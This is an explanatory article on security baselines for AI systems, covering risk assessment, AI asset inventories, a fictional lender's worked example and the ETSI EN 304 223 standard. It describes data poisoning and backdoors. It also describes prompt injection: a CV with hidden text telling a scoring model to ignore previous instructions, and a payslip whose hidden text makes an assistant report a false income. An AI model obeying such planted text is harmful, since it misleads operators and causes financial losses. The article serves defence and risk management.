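# Security baselines for AI and machine-learning systems: risk assessment, asset inventory and minimum controls

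## What a security baseline is and why AI systems strain the usual ones

A security baseline is the minimum set of protective measures that every computer system of a given class must have, before its owner adds measures for that system's particular risks. Governments and standards bodies have written baselines for ordinary IT for decades. In the 2020s they began to write them for AI systems, which are software built around a model that has learned its behaviour from data. AI systems run on ordinary servers, so ordinary measures protect much of them. However, they also contain parts that the usual baselines do not cover, such as the learned numbers inside the model, and some attacks on them do not require a break-in.

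### Basic terms

*Cyber Essentials* (2026) sets out the requirements of a baseline scheme that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs for organisations of every size. It gives the example of Jody, a user who opens a malicious link or email attachment while working in an administrator account. The ransomware that arrives with it acquires Jody's privileges and encrypts all the data on the network, far more than it could have reached from a standard account.

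An asset is anything of value that needs protection, in this case the data. A threat is whoever or whatever might do harm, here criminals with ransomware. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets them succeed, such as Jody's use of an administrator's privileges for everyday work. Risk combines all three with how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The UK Government Security Group's *Performing a security risk assessment* offers a one-sentence pattern for writing down a risk. For Jody's employer, the sentence would be: there is a risk that criminals encrypt the company's files by exploiting the everyday use of an administrator's account, resulting in lost work and a ransom demand. The Group recommends scoring likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two, so a 4 for each gives 16 out of 25, a high risk.

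A control is a technical or organisational measure that lowers a risk. For example, Cyber Essentials requires staff to keep separate accounts for administrative work and never read email or browse the web in them. Ransomware in a standard account can still encrypt whatever that account can reach. Security professionals call the risk that remains after a control is in place the residual risk.

They also sort harm into three kinds. An asset loses confidentiality when the wrong people see it and integrity when someone tampers with it. It loses availability when the people who need it cannot use it, which is what happened at Jody's employer.

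### A floor or a first draft

The *baseline* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions, some of which refer to a system's hardware and software at a given moment rather than to controls. When people do use the word for controls, they can mean either a fixed minimum for everyone or a starting set that each organisation adjusts to its own risks.

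Cyber Essentials is a fixed minimum of five controls (firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection). An organisation that wants the certificate must meet every requirement for the systems in scope. The requirements are concrete, such as installing fixes for critical or high-risk flaws within 14 days of their release. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* recommends the scheme as a minimum for every organisation. *10 Steps to Cyber Security* advises that such a baseline can sometimes replace a detailed risk assessment, but that it has limitations on its own.

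Under NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, a US federal agency first rates the potential damage from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability as low, moderate or high. The highest of the three ratings determines which of three lists of controls the agency starts from. The agency then tailors the list by removing, adding or adjusting controls to fit the system, and it must justify and record every removal. The lists are based on stated assumptions, for instance that the system is on a network and has many users. They do not account for malicious insiders or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time), so an agency that faces either will probably need more controls than its list contains.

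A fixed minimum and a starting set have conflicting requirements. A fixed minimum has to suit the smallest firm that must meet it, so it stays short enough for an assessor to check line by line, and it is only useful if nobody is exempt. A starting set can be long because users are expected to cut it, so the result depends on how well they justify the cuts. Small organisations would be overwhelmed if the long list became a fixed minimum, and NIST itself notes that municipalities and small businesses may lack the staff its baselines presuppose. The short list would soon stop being a minimum if everyone could tailor it. US practice mixes the two approaches, since federal agencies must implement a minimum set of controls and may not tailor out any that the law requires.

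AI makes the choice harder because the term covers both spam filters and agents, which are systems that take actions through tools, such as sending messages or changing files. A set of minimum controls that fits both will probably contain little that is specific to AI.

### What there is to protect

An ordinary asset list covers laptops, servers, software and databases. An AI system adds the items below, listed in the order they arise as a team builds and deploys it. Few organisations hold all of them. For example, a company that rents a model from a provider usually has neither the training data nor the weights.

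| Asset | What it is | How it can suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns | Secrecy: personal records leak. Integrity: someone plants false examples. |
| Code | The scripts and libraries that prepare data and train and run the model | Integrity: a doctored library runs an attacker's commands. |
| Weights | The learned numbers that make a trained model work | Secrecy: whoever copies them has the model. Integrity: small changes alter its behaviour. |
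| Configuration and prompts | Settings, including the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model | Integrity: one changed line affects every answer. Secrecy: outsiders learn the operator's rules. |
| Retrieval stores | Documents that the system looks up and adds to the model's input | Secrecy: users see passages meant for others. Integrity: a planted document steers the answers. |
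| Serving endpoints | The network addresses that accept queries | Availability: a flood of costly queries shuts out real users. |
| Logs | Records of queries, answers and actions | Secrecy: they hold whatever users typed. Integrity: an intruder erases the traces. |
| Tool credentials | The keys that let the system into mailboxes, databases or payment services | Secrecy: a thief can use them directly. |

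Damage to one item on this list spreads to the items below it. Bad training data produce bad weights, and nobody can see the problem by opening the weights file, because it contains only a long series of numbers. This is one reason Microsoft's *AI risk assessment*, a guide for companies that use machine learning, recommends treating datasets as separate assets, with versions, owners and access rules. If a team finds that a live model was trained on untracked data, the guide recommends withdrawing the model until the team can match it to a known dataset.

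### Five attacks and how far ordinary controls reach

Patching removes known flaws from software, and access management controls who can use which systems and data. Together they protect fairly well against unsafe model files, partly against data poisoning and prompt injection, and hardly at all against model extraction and membership inference, which an attacker can carry out as a paying customer.

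Some model file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs when someone loads the file. A developer who downloads an unsafe model file from a public site may therefore be installing malware. The usual rules against untrusted software apply if the organisation counts models as software. If it classifies them as data, an approved program may load the malicious file without triggering an alert. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, lets the developer confirm that the download matches what the supplier released, but it gives no protection if the supplier is the attacker. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats malicious code from suppliers as a form of model poisoning and calls protection against such poisoning a critical open problem.

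Data poisoning means planting malicious data in training material to change how a model behaves. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that kept learning from its conversations. Users corrupted it in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. In a variant called a backdoor, the model works normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen, such as a small patch in an image. Access management keeps outsiders away from a company's own datasets, but it doesn't protect data from the public web, which an attacker can poison without access to the company's systems. A poisoned model also can't be patched in the usual sense. Fixing it means detecting the poisoning, then retraining the model or pruning away the damage. NIST describes targeted poisoning as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

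In model extraction, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to work out its parameters or to build an imitation that performs about as well. Ordinary access controls are the right defence against someone copying the weights from a server, but extraction works through the model's normal query interface. Operators can limit the number of queries and watch for unusual patterns, but NIST warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around both measures.

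Membership inference determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A common method relies on models making smaller errors on examples they were trained on. If a model was trained on the records of patients with a rare disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. The serious defence is differential privacy, a family of methods that add calculated noise during training so that no single record can influence the result by much. This puts a mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn about any one record. It also tends to reduce accuracy, so organisations often choose weak settings, and it gives no guarantee against model extraction because it protects only the training data.

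Prompt injection is the attack that existing security habits fit worst. The attacker hides instructions in text that a model will process, so that the system acts against its operator's wishes. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, gives the example of a job candidate who adds hidden text to a CV, telling the recruiter's scoring model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. SQL injection is a similar attack on databases, but web developers can prevent it because a database engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model can't enforce that separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever be able to prevent prompt injection completely.

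Access management still matters here because it determines how much a successful injection can reach. David C favours reducing a model's privileges to the level of whichever party's text it is processing. A system reading email from a stranger could then do only what its owner would allow that stranger to do. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the advice is to consider not using a language model for the job.

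### From interviews to guidelines, 2020 to 2023

Security baselines for AI grew out of a finding that few organisations were prepared. For *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), all at Microsoft, interviewed the developer in charge of machine learning and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. They report in their introduction that 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to secure their systems. Their detailed findings give 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. One would expect this sample to be better prepared than most, since ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms and none were startups. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One analyst, busy with phishing and malware, said that such attacks looked "futuristic". Many security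 staff assumed that the popular machine-learning toolkits were already hardened against them.

Ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and six said model theft. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain or on software dependencies. (The published counts add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, although each could pick only one attack.) The sample is small and mostly from the United States and Europe. However, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a user study modelled on the Microsoft interviews, cites separate interviews by Boenisch and colleagues with 72 participants, who also showed low awareness of such threats because functionality came first.

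In December 2021, Microsoft followed up with *Best practices for AI security risk management*. The company explained that it had not wanted to invent a new process for overworked security teams and believed they could adapt existing practices. It took the controls of ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and organised them by stage of AI development, from data collection to incident response. Each entry pairs a control with the threat it addresses. Microsoft advises organisations with no security programme to start elsewhere, because AI systems depend on ordinary IT.

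That was a sensible bet and has mostly held up, but such lists age quickly. The guidance's sample table of attacks rates poisoning as unlikely but damaging, and extraction as likely but of low impact. It does not include prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022.

In November 2023 the NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with partner agencies from other countries, published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. The agencies arranged their advice by stage of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. The guidelines were voluntary, but they influenced formal standards. The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) lists them as a reference for seven of its thirteen principles.

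An organisation that wants to turn such advice into a working baseline has four tasks. It must list its AI assets, in a spreadsheet or a machine-readable AI bill of materials, because it cannot protect models it has forgotten about. It must assess the risks to those assets and set minimum controls for every system. It must also map its legal duties onto those controls to find out which duties the controls already meet and where the law requires more.

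## From risk assessment to minimum controls: a worked example of a lender

The lender in this example and all its figures are fictional. It has 120 staff, receives 50,000 loan applications a year and uses two AI systems. The first is a credit-scoring model that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay. The lender's own analysts trained it on past loans. The second is an assistant built on an outside provider's language model. It reads the payslips and bank statements that applicants upload, extracts their income and writes a summary for the loan officer, who makes the decision.

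The lender follows NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which applies to computer systems of every kind. The procedure has four steps: prepare the assessment, conduct it, communicate the results and keep them up to date. Most of the work is in the second step. Assessors identify who or what might cause harm, what could happen, and which weaknesses and circumstances would contribute. They then estimate likelihood and impact and combine the two into a level of risk. NIST expects assessors to go back and forth between these tasks and allows them to change the order.

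### Scope and a first list of assets

The head of lending, the lead developer and the security manager form the assessment team. They want to know which controls the two systems need before the lender renews its contract with the provider. The assessment covers both systems and the connections to the loan database. It excludes the provider's data centre, which the team cannot inspect, and the team records the assumption that the provider protects it as the contract requires.

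The team also has to decide what to do about fraudsters who use AI to forge payslips. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary NIST draft, treats securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as three separate areas of work. Forged payslips belong to the third area and would be a problem even for a lender that used no AI, so the team leaves them to the company's fraud department.

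The first list has ten assets. Five belong to the scoring model: the records of past loans, the training code with its libraries, the weights, the settings (including the score below which the lender refuses a loan) and the service that returns scores. The other five belong to the assistant: the system prompt, the store of uploaded documents, the connection to the provider's model, the key that opens that connection, and the logs.

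### Tracing an attack, and which comes first

Threat modelling means working out how an attacker could use what they can access to reach what they want. Here the team starts with applicants, who are allowed to upload documents and so don't need to break in. In an ordinary assessment, it would probably start with intruders and dishonest staff.

Suppose an applicant adds white text on a white background to a payslip, telling the assistant to report a monthly income of £6,000. The assistant puts that figure in its summary, and a busy loan officer approves the loan. The team then asks where else the figure goes. The lead developer remembers a nightly job, which nobody had listed, that copies extracted incomes into the records of past loans. The analysts will retrain the scoring model from those records. The hidden instruction could therefore corrupt next year's scoring model as well as win the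 applicant a loan.

The practical order is to make a quick inventory, assess its risks, correct the inventory, and repeat until a round finds no new asset that matters. The lender needed a rough list before it could ask where the income figure goes, and it needed the attack to discover that the list was incomplete. It needed two rounds in all. ETSI requires the inventory to include the dependencies between assets, and it is hard to see how anyone could find those without tracing attacks or failures through the system.

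NIST gives a related reason for repeating the assessment, which is that any single starting point can hide some risks. An assessment can start from threats, from assets and the harm they could suffer, or from vulnerabilities, and NIST recommends adding a second of these. The NCSC's risk guidance, revised in June 2023, offers both component-driven and system-driven methods, according to JD Supra. A component-driven method would examine the nightly job only once someone had listed it. A system-driven method starts from an outcome the lender wants to prevent, such as loans granted on false incomes, so it is more likely to find the job if nobody has listed it.

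### Scores, treatment and sign-off

The team multiplies a likelihood score by an impact score, as in the ransomware example, and ties each score to a range so that the results are comparable.

| Score | Likelihood: how often it happens | Impact: cost of one event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in 10 years | Under £1,000 |
| 2 | Once in 10 years to once a year | £1,000 to £10,000 |
| 3 | 1 to 10 times a year | £10,000 to £100,000 |
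| 4 | 10 to 100 times a year | £100,000 to £1 million |
| 5 | More than 100 times a year | Over £1 million |

The frequencies come from the scale that NIST suggests for errors, accidents and natural events. NIST's scale for attacks has only verbal labels, such as "highly likely", so using frequencies for attacks is the lender's own choice.

NIST divides the likelihood of an attack into the chance that someone tries it and the chance that the attempt does harm. An organisation may combine the two ratings by any rule it states, such as taking the higher, the lower or a weighted average. The lender can estimate both parts from evidence for hidden instructions. Its staff search 5,000 of last year's applications and find 12 with hidden instructions, which suggests about 120 a year. They then upload 100 test documents containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them in 50. At that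 rate, about 60 attacks a year would succeed, which gives a likelihood of 4.

AI makes this part easier because a team can run a model on as many test documents as it likes. However, the result applies only to the version the team tested and to tricks like the ones it tried.

| | Risk | Before | Main controls | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An intruder copies applicants' documents | 2 × 5 = 10 | Access for loan officers only; deletion after 90 days | 1 × 4 = 4 |
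| 2 | A malicious library runs in the training environment | 2 × 5 = 10 | Verified versions; no connection from there to customer data | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 3 | The provider's service fails and the assistant stops | 3 × 3 = 9 | A rehearsed manual procedure | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 4 | A provider's update makes the assistant misread payslips | 3 × 3 = 9 | Tests before the lender switches versions | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| 5 | Brokers send trial applications to learn which answers win approval | 3 × 3 = 9 | A limit for each broker; alerts for near-identical applications | 2 × 3 = 6 |
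| 6 | Hidden instructions in a document produce a false income | 4 × 2 = 8 | An ordinary program recalculates income from the bank statement; an officer checks any difference | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| 7 | False records enter the training data | 2 × 4 = 8 | Two people approve each dataset; the nightly job copies only confirmed incomes | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| 8 | Someone changes the approval threshold without review | 2 × 4 = 8 | A second person approves every change | 1 × 4 = 4 |

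The lender's policy is to treat every risk that scores 8 or more. Treatment can mean reducing a risk, avoiding it, or sharing or transferring it, for example through insurance. The team avoids one risk by dropping a plan to let the assistant email applicants about missing documents, so the register has no line for it. The team reduces the rest. Since no patch will stop hidden instructions, the controls on line 6 limit what happens after the assistant follows one.

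The "after" column contains the residual risks. Under the lender's policy, a manager must accept any risk that scores from 5 to 7, and five do. The head of lending signs for them because loan losses come out of that department's budget and the security manager has no authority to accept them. The signature lapses after twelve months or when the provider changes its model, whichever comes first. NIST calls the usefulness of any risk assessment "bounded in time", and that time can be short for a system built on someone else's model. ETSI also requires a new threat review whenever a new setting comes into use.

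### What the scores hide

The register ranks a provider outage (9) above hidden instructions (8), but hidden instructions have the higher expected yearly loss, which is frequency multiplied by cost. The lender expects two outages a year at £20,000 each, for a total of £40,000. It expects 60 successful hidden instructions a year at an average of £5,000 each, since some of the borrowers repay, for a total of £300,000.

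Switching to the five-by-five matrix in NIST's guide would not help, because its risk level is never higher than the impact level. The outage would rate moderate, and the hidden instructions would rate low even though they occur 60 times a year.

The scores are also a poor measure of how much the controls achieve. A manual procedure cuts the cost of an outage to £8,000, which saves £24,000 a year and lowers the score by three points. Recalculating incomes cuts successful attacks from 60 to 6, which saves £270,000 but lowers the score by only two points.

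The best-known case against such tables is *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008). Tony Cox, a mathematician who studies risk, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Different users may also give opposite ratings to the same risk. Cox concluded that nobody can allocate a budget effectively from the categories alone.

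*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example of Cox's that resembles the lender's. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the weekly leak arguably gets the higher rating, even though the small leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week. The paper lists 24 problems with such methods. The most basic is that ranks only put things in order, so multiplying them has no defined meaning. Each step on the lender's scales stands for roughly a tenfold increase, yet going from 4 to 5 on one of them raises the product by only a quarter.

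Cox's harshest finding is that a risk matrix can do worse than chance when severe events are rare and mild ones frequent. In a simple example, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75. The matrix rates a risk as medium if either number is above 0.5 and as low otherwise. An event with a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 rates low, although the product of the two is 0.14. An event with a frequency of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates medium, although the product is 0.09. Every low risk in this example has a higher product than every medium one, so a manager would do better choosing between them at random. Many security risks follow this pattern, with constant small frauds and rare disasters.

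The ranking does the lender limited harm because it treats every risk that scores 8 or more. The harm would be greater if the lender could afford to treat only three of the eight. The lender can also correct line 6 while keeping the matrix. NIST allows assessors to define an event as repeated harm and rate the total impact. A year of hidden instructions costs £300,000, which is an impact of 4, and happens every year, which is a likelihood of 3. The score therefore becomes 12, and the risk moves to the top. This fix is useful, but it also shows how much a score depends on how someone words the event.

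Critics of risk matrices usually want real quantities instead. Krisper recommends estimating each input as a range, simulating many possible years, and comparing the resulting losses with what the organisation is willing to bear. But the quantities may be invented, an objection that Donn Parker, a security consultant, raised in a 2007 column in Communications of the ACM, a year before Cox's article. Parker argued that nobody can measure the frequency and impact of rare attacks, because they depend on unknown enemies who switch to another weakness when defenders fix the first. Victims also keep their losses secret, so there is too little data.

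Other practitioners agreed. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on FAIR* (2007) criticised FAIR, a method for calculating risk from estimated factors, because all its derived values rest on estimates that people can dispute. The security consultancy Fred Cohen & Associates (2009) rejected both probabilistic analysis and the usual charts of likelihood and consequence.

Both sides are right, but about different risks in the register. No intruder has ever stolen the lender's documents, so nobody at the company can say whether one theft in five years or one in fifty is the closer estimate. If a theft would cost £2 million, the expected yearly loss is £400,000 at the first rate and £40,000 at the second. These averages also don't show that a single theft might bankrupt the lender.

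Hidden instructions are different because the lender has counted some of them. It found twelve in a one-tenth sample, which is consistent with about 60 to 210 attempts a year. If half succeed, the yearly loss is between £150,000 and £525,000. Even the lower figure is well above the cost of outages, and the two risks would change order only if fewer than eight attacks a year succeeded. Parker accepted this kind of calculation for steady losses such as virus attacks, where a firm can draw on its own experience.

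So the lender calculates risk where it has counts and uses the scores as a rough filter elsewhere. NIST cautions that risk assessments are "often not precise instruments of measurement". For rare attacks, Parker proposed diligence instead: well-known good controls, compliance with the law, and more protection than comparable firms have. That is close to an argument for a security baseline, since a firm can adopt a control that most systems need without first guessing the odds of a disaster.

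### From five assessments to one minimum

The lender has three more AI systems and assesses them in the same way. A collections agent writes to borrowers who are behind on their loans, reads their replies and can change their payment plans. A forecasting model, which the analysts trained on monthly totals, predicts demand for loans. A search tool, hosted by a supplier, answers employees' questions about company policy.

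NIST distinguishes risk assessments of single systems, business processes and the whole organisation. It mentions minimum controls for everyone as one possible result of an organisation-wide assessment. It also suggests rating how widespread a condition is, from a few systems to all of them, to decide at which level to respond. Each organisation decides how widespread a condition must be before it responds at a higher level.

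The lender includes a control in the minimum if it lowers a risk in at least four of the five systems and takes no more than five staff days per system per year. Every other control applies only under a stated condition, such as when a system holds personal data, takes input from outside or can act. Outside testers would probably find faults in all five systems, but at £15,000 a time they are too expensive for the minimum, so the lender hires them only for systems that can act.

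The lender asks what each control adds to the ones it has already chosen. Working down a ranked list would be simpler still, but it can waste money. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) showed that this method may not produce the best set of measures when their effects overlap. Suppose that recalculating incomes and adding a second loan officer would each stop 90% of false incomes, so both rank near the top. Once the recalculation has saved £270,000 a year, the second officer can save at most another £30,000, and nothing if both controls miss the same cases.

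The table groups the resulting controls by ETSI's five stages of a system's life. The number in brackets is how many of the five systems the control would help. The company's ordinary IT controls, such as patching and separate administrator accounts, also apply, as do any that the law requires.

| Stage | Control | Applies to | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | List the system's assets and connections and assess its risks | All (5) | System owner | Inventory entry and signed register, both under a year old |
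| Design | Grant only the access the system needs | All (5) | Head of IT | Current list of permissions |
| Design | Have a person confirm important actions | Systems that can act (1) | Business manager | Record of confirmations and refusals |
| Development | Fix and verify versions of downloaded libraries and models | All (4) | Lead developer | Build record with matching hashes |
| Development | Have two people approve each training dataset | Models trained in-house (2) | Head of analytics | Dataset hash with two names |
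| Deployment | Run a fixed set of tests before each release or provider update | All (5) | Lead developer | Dated results for the version in use |
| Deployment | Test with hidden instructions | Language models that read outsiders' text (2) | Security manager | Share of test attacks that succeeded |
| Deployment | Hire outside testers | Systems that can act (5, but costly) | Security manager | Report and list of repairs |
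| Maintenance | Have two people approve changes to settings and prompts | All (5) | System owner | Change record |
| Maintenance | Log queries, changes and actions | All (5) | Head of IT | An entry that staff can retrieve on request |
| Maintenance | Keep the last working version and rehearse going back to it | All (5) | Lead developer | Date and duration of the last rehearsal |
| Maintenance | Limit queries per person | Systems with input from outside (3) | Head of IT | Result of a test that exceeds the limit |
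| Maintenance | Delete personal data on a fixed schedule | Systems with personal data (3) | Data protection officer | Monthly deletion report |
| End of life | Revoke keys and delete models, data and settings | All (5) | Head of IT | Disposal record and a failed login with the old key |

Eight controls apply to every system. The forecasting model needs one more because the analysts trained it in-house, and the collections agent, the riskiest system, needs five more. These conditional controls apply as soon as a change to a system meets their conditions. If the lender revived its plan to let the assistant send emails, the assistant would count as a system that can act, and the lender would need outside testers and a person to confirm the emails.

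The rule counts systems but ignores how much harm each could do, so a company with many harmless tools and one dangerous agent would get minimum controls suited to the tools. Five systems are also a small sample, and adding a sixth could change whether a control is included in the minimum. A lender with no assessments of its own would do better to start from a published baseline and adjust it.

### Exceptions that expire

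A control is not applicable when the system has nothing for it to act on. The owner of the policy search tool marks the control on downloads this way because employees download no model or library to use the tool. An exception covers a control that would help but that the system does not have. For example, the lender cannot meet the requirement to keep an earlier version of the search tool, because the supplier updates it without notice and offers no way to go back.

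The owner of the tool applies for an exception on 1 December 2026. In the application, the owner names the missing control, scores the risk without it (3 × 2 = 6) and proposes, as a substitute, that employees go back to the written handbook if the tool fails its weekly tests. The head of operations, who does not own the tool, approves the exception until 31 May 2027, a month before the contract comes up for renewal. The head of IT switches the tool off on 31 May unless the supplier has solved the problem or the chief executive has granted the one extension the lender allows.

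Because each exception has an expiry date, someone has to review a decision that may have made sense only for a while. NIST gives the example of a substitute control whose assessment may be valid only until the next release of the product it compensates for. Without a date, a temporary gap can become permanent once the people who approved it move on. The lender also counts its exceptions by control. If three of the five systems need an exception to the same control, the baseline is probably at fault, and the lender looks for a version of the control that its systems can meet.

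## The European baseline standard, ETSI EN 304 223

Europe's formal baseline for AI systems is EN 304 223, which the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published in December 2025. ETSI (2026) describes itself as a non-profit with over 900 member organisations and one of three European standards organisations that the EU officially recognises.

The requirements take up six pages. They cover AI systems meant for real use, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build purely for research.

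### From a British code to a European Standard

The text comes from the UK government, which wanted a voluntary code for AI security and then a global standard based on it. It consulted the public from May to August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. It published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. The code builds on the international guidelines of November 2023, and the government asked readers to treat it as an addition to its general code of practice for software.

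ETSI completed its own version, the technical specification TS 104 223, on 15 April 2025. The approval procedure for European Standards, in which national standards bodies comment and vote on the text, ran from 8 September to 8 December, and ETSI adopted the standard on the last day.

The requirements hardly changed between the British code and the European Standard. Both have the same 13 principles, and most of their provisions match word for word. ETSI widened the definition of a system operator to include whoever maintains a system, and it added notes on how the standard's roles may correspond to those in the EU AI Act.

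The document's status changed from a technical specification, which national standards bodies are free to ignore, to a European Standard, which they must adopt. ETSI required them to announce it by 31 March 2026 and, by 30 September 2026, to publish or endorse it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard. Compliance is still voluntary for companies unless a law or contract requires it.

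### Phases, provisions and "shall"

The standard has five phases, from design to end of life. Each phase contains one or more principles, such as "Secure the supply chain", and each principle consists of numbered provisions. In the number 5.2.1-3.1, for example, 5.2 stands for the development phase, 5.2.1 for the principle on assets, and 3.1 for a provision that adds detail to provision 3. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported a total of 72 provisions in the April specification, and the European Standard has the same number.

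In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. ETSI's drafting rules forbid "must" except in quotations. Organisations don't have to claim conformity with a voluntary standard, but if they do, they have to meet every requirement that applies to them. The provisions divide as follows.

| Phase | Principles | Only "shall" | Only "should" | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
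| Design | 1 to 4 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| Development | 5 to 9 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 31 |
| Deployment | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Maintenance | 11 and 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| End of life | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 45 | 23 | 4 | 72 |

The phases are a rough guide to when a duty applies. Testing and the asset inventory both fall under the development phase, although operators need them for as long as a system runs. The deployment phase covers only the information and support operators give users.

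Maintenance is the only phase in which recommendations outnumber requirements. This is a weakness because AI systems can change substantially after launch. For example, EN 304 223 recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again (5.4.1-2).

Some recommendations become requirements in certain circumstances. Developers and operators should make it possible for people to oversee a system (5.1.4-1). If they rely on that oversight to lower a risk, they must build and verify technical measures to support it (5.1.4-3). The fictional lender relies on oversight because a loan officer checks any income that differs from the bank statement. It would therefore have to show that officers see those differences clearly enough to act on them.

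### Developers, system operators and data custodians

A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys a model or system in its own infrastructure or keeps it running. Contractors who do this for other organisations are also system operators. A data custodian controls who may use the data, looks after its integrity or sets the policies for its use. One organisation can hold several roles, and the lender holds all three for its scoring model.

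The assistant is harder to classify. The outside provider is a developer because it created the language model, and the lender is a system operator. The lender may also be a developer, because it wrote the system prompt and connected the model to a store of documents, which sounds like creating a system. However, the UK government's code includes a table of typical cases that lists an organisation using only third-party AI components as likely to be just an operator, though ETSI left this table out of its standard.

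Whether the lender counts as a developer matters because developers have duties that operators do not, such as keeping an audit trail of a system's models, datasets and prompts (5.1.2-3). The provider cannot know why the lender changed the lender's prompt, so if the lender is not a developer, nobody has to record the reason. The lender would do better to assume that it is both a developer and an operator.

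ETSI also defines two groups that the other three have to inform or support. End-users are the employees and consumers who use a system. ETSI defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are not directly affected by AI systems or by decisions based on them. Under a literal reading, an applicant rejected by the scoring model belongs to neither group. The British code has the same wording, so at least one round of review left it unchanged.

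### What the main provisions require

Most provisions are a sentence or two long. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) goes through each one with examples for four scenarios: a chatbot built on a rented model, a fraud-detection model, a provider of a large language model, and a small organisation that develops an openly available one. The lender's assistant resembles the chatbot, and its scoring model resembles the fraud-detection model.

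**Threat modelling (5.1.3).** Developers and operators must analyse threats and manage the risks. They should review the analysis regularly and cover attacks specific to AI. ETSI's examples are data poisoning, membership inference and model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive facts about the training data from a model's answers. Prompt injection appears only in the standard's introduction, so a lender that analysed only those three attacks would miss the hidden instructions in its payslips.

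Developers must also manage the risk from functions that a system does not need. If a chatbot handles only text but its model also accepts speech, the guide suggests blocking the speech functions. When developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the operators, who must tell the end-users. In the guide's example, which is close to the lender's case, a chatbot that summarises documents may be vulnerable to hidden instructions, so its developers warn the operators, who can then check PDFs.

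**Inventory and recovery (5.2.1).** All three roles must keep a comprehensive inventory of their assets and the connections between them. They must also have tools to track, authenticate, secure and version-control those assets. For a fraud detector, the guide recommends a register of every model with its version, source, datasets and any retraining. A machine-readable bill of materials is optional.

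Operators must adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but being able to restore a "known good state" is only a recommendation. The practical reason is that, according to the guide, going back may not always be possible, and the developer may then have to train a new model. An old copy of the lender's scoring model helps only if the lender trained it before the false records arrived. The lender can back up the assistant's prompt and documents, but it has no copy of the provider's model.

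**Separate environments (5.2.2).** Developers must build and tune models in dedicated environments that are protected by technical barriers, and each person may have only the access they need. Non-public training data may exist only in these environments. ETSI presumably means the copy that analysts use for training, because the lender could not otherwise comply: its records of past loans are also live business records. The guide suggests using anonymised or artificial transactions for development work, and an automated process for moving tested models into live use once someone has approved them.

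These barriers keep training data from leaking out, but the lender's nightly job brings data in. Under provision 5.2.1-4.1, developers, operators and custodians must check and clean data when they design a model, and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning.

**Poorly documented models (5.2.3).** An operator may use a poorly documented or poorly secured model if it can justify the choice in writing, for instance because there is no other supplier. It must also assess the risk, put other controls in place and share the documentation with end-users. In the guide's example, a vendor finds a fraud-detection model on a public site that produces fewer false alarms than any rival. The model has no documentation, and its developer can't supply any. The vendor records how the model compares with the alternatives and scans the file for malicious code. It tries the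 model on low-risk cases, hires former members of the original development team to help with testing, and tells the customers involved.

All of that is a lot of work for one download, but it would probably keep a company safe enough. The provision itself calls only for a reason, a risk assessment and some mitigating controls. It doesn't rule out any model, but it makes careless choices take more work.

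**Hashes and data sources (5.2.4).** Developers must publish cryptographic hashes for the model components they release. They must also document where they obtained public training data and how they used it. ETSI requires this documentation because if developers discover poisoned data, they will probably do so after training. Suppose a security researcher reports that an attacker controlled a certain website for two weeks in March. A developer can look up whether the poisoned pages are in its data if it recorded each page's address and the time it was copied, but not if it noted only "public websites". ETSI requires the record but only recommends including the address and time.

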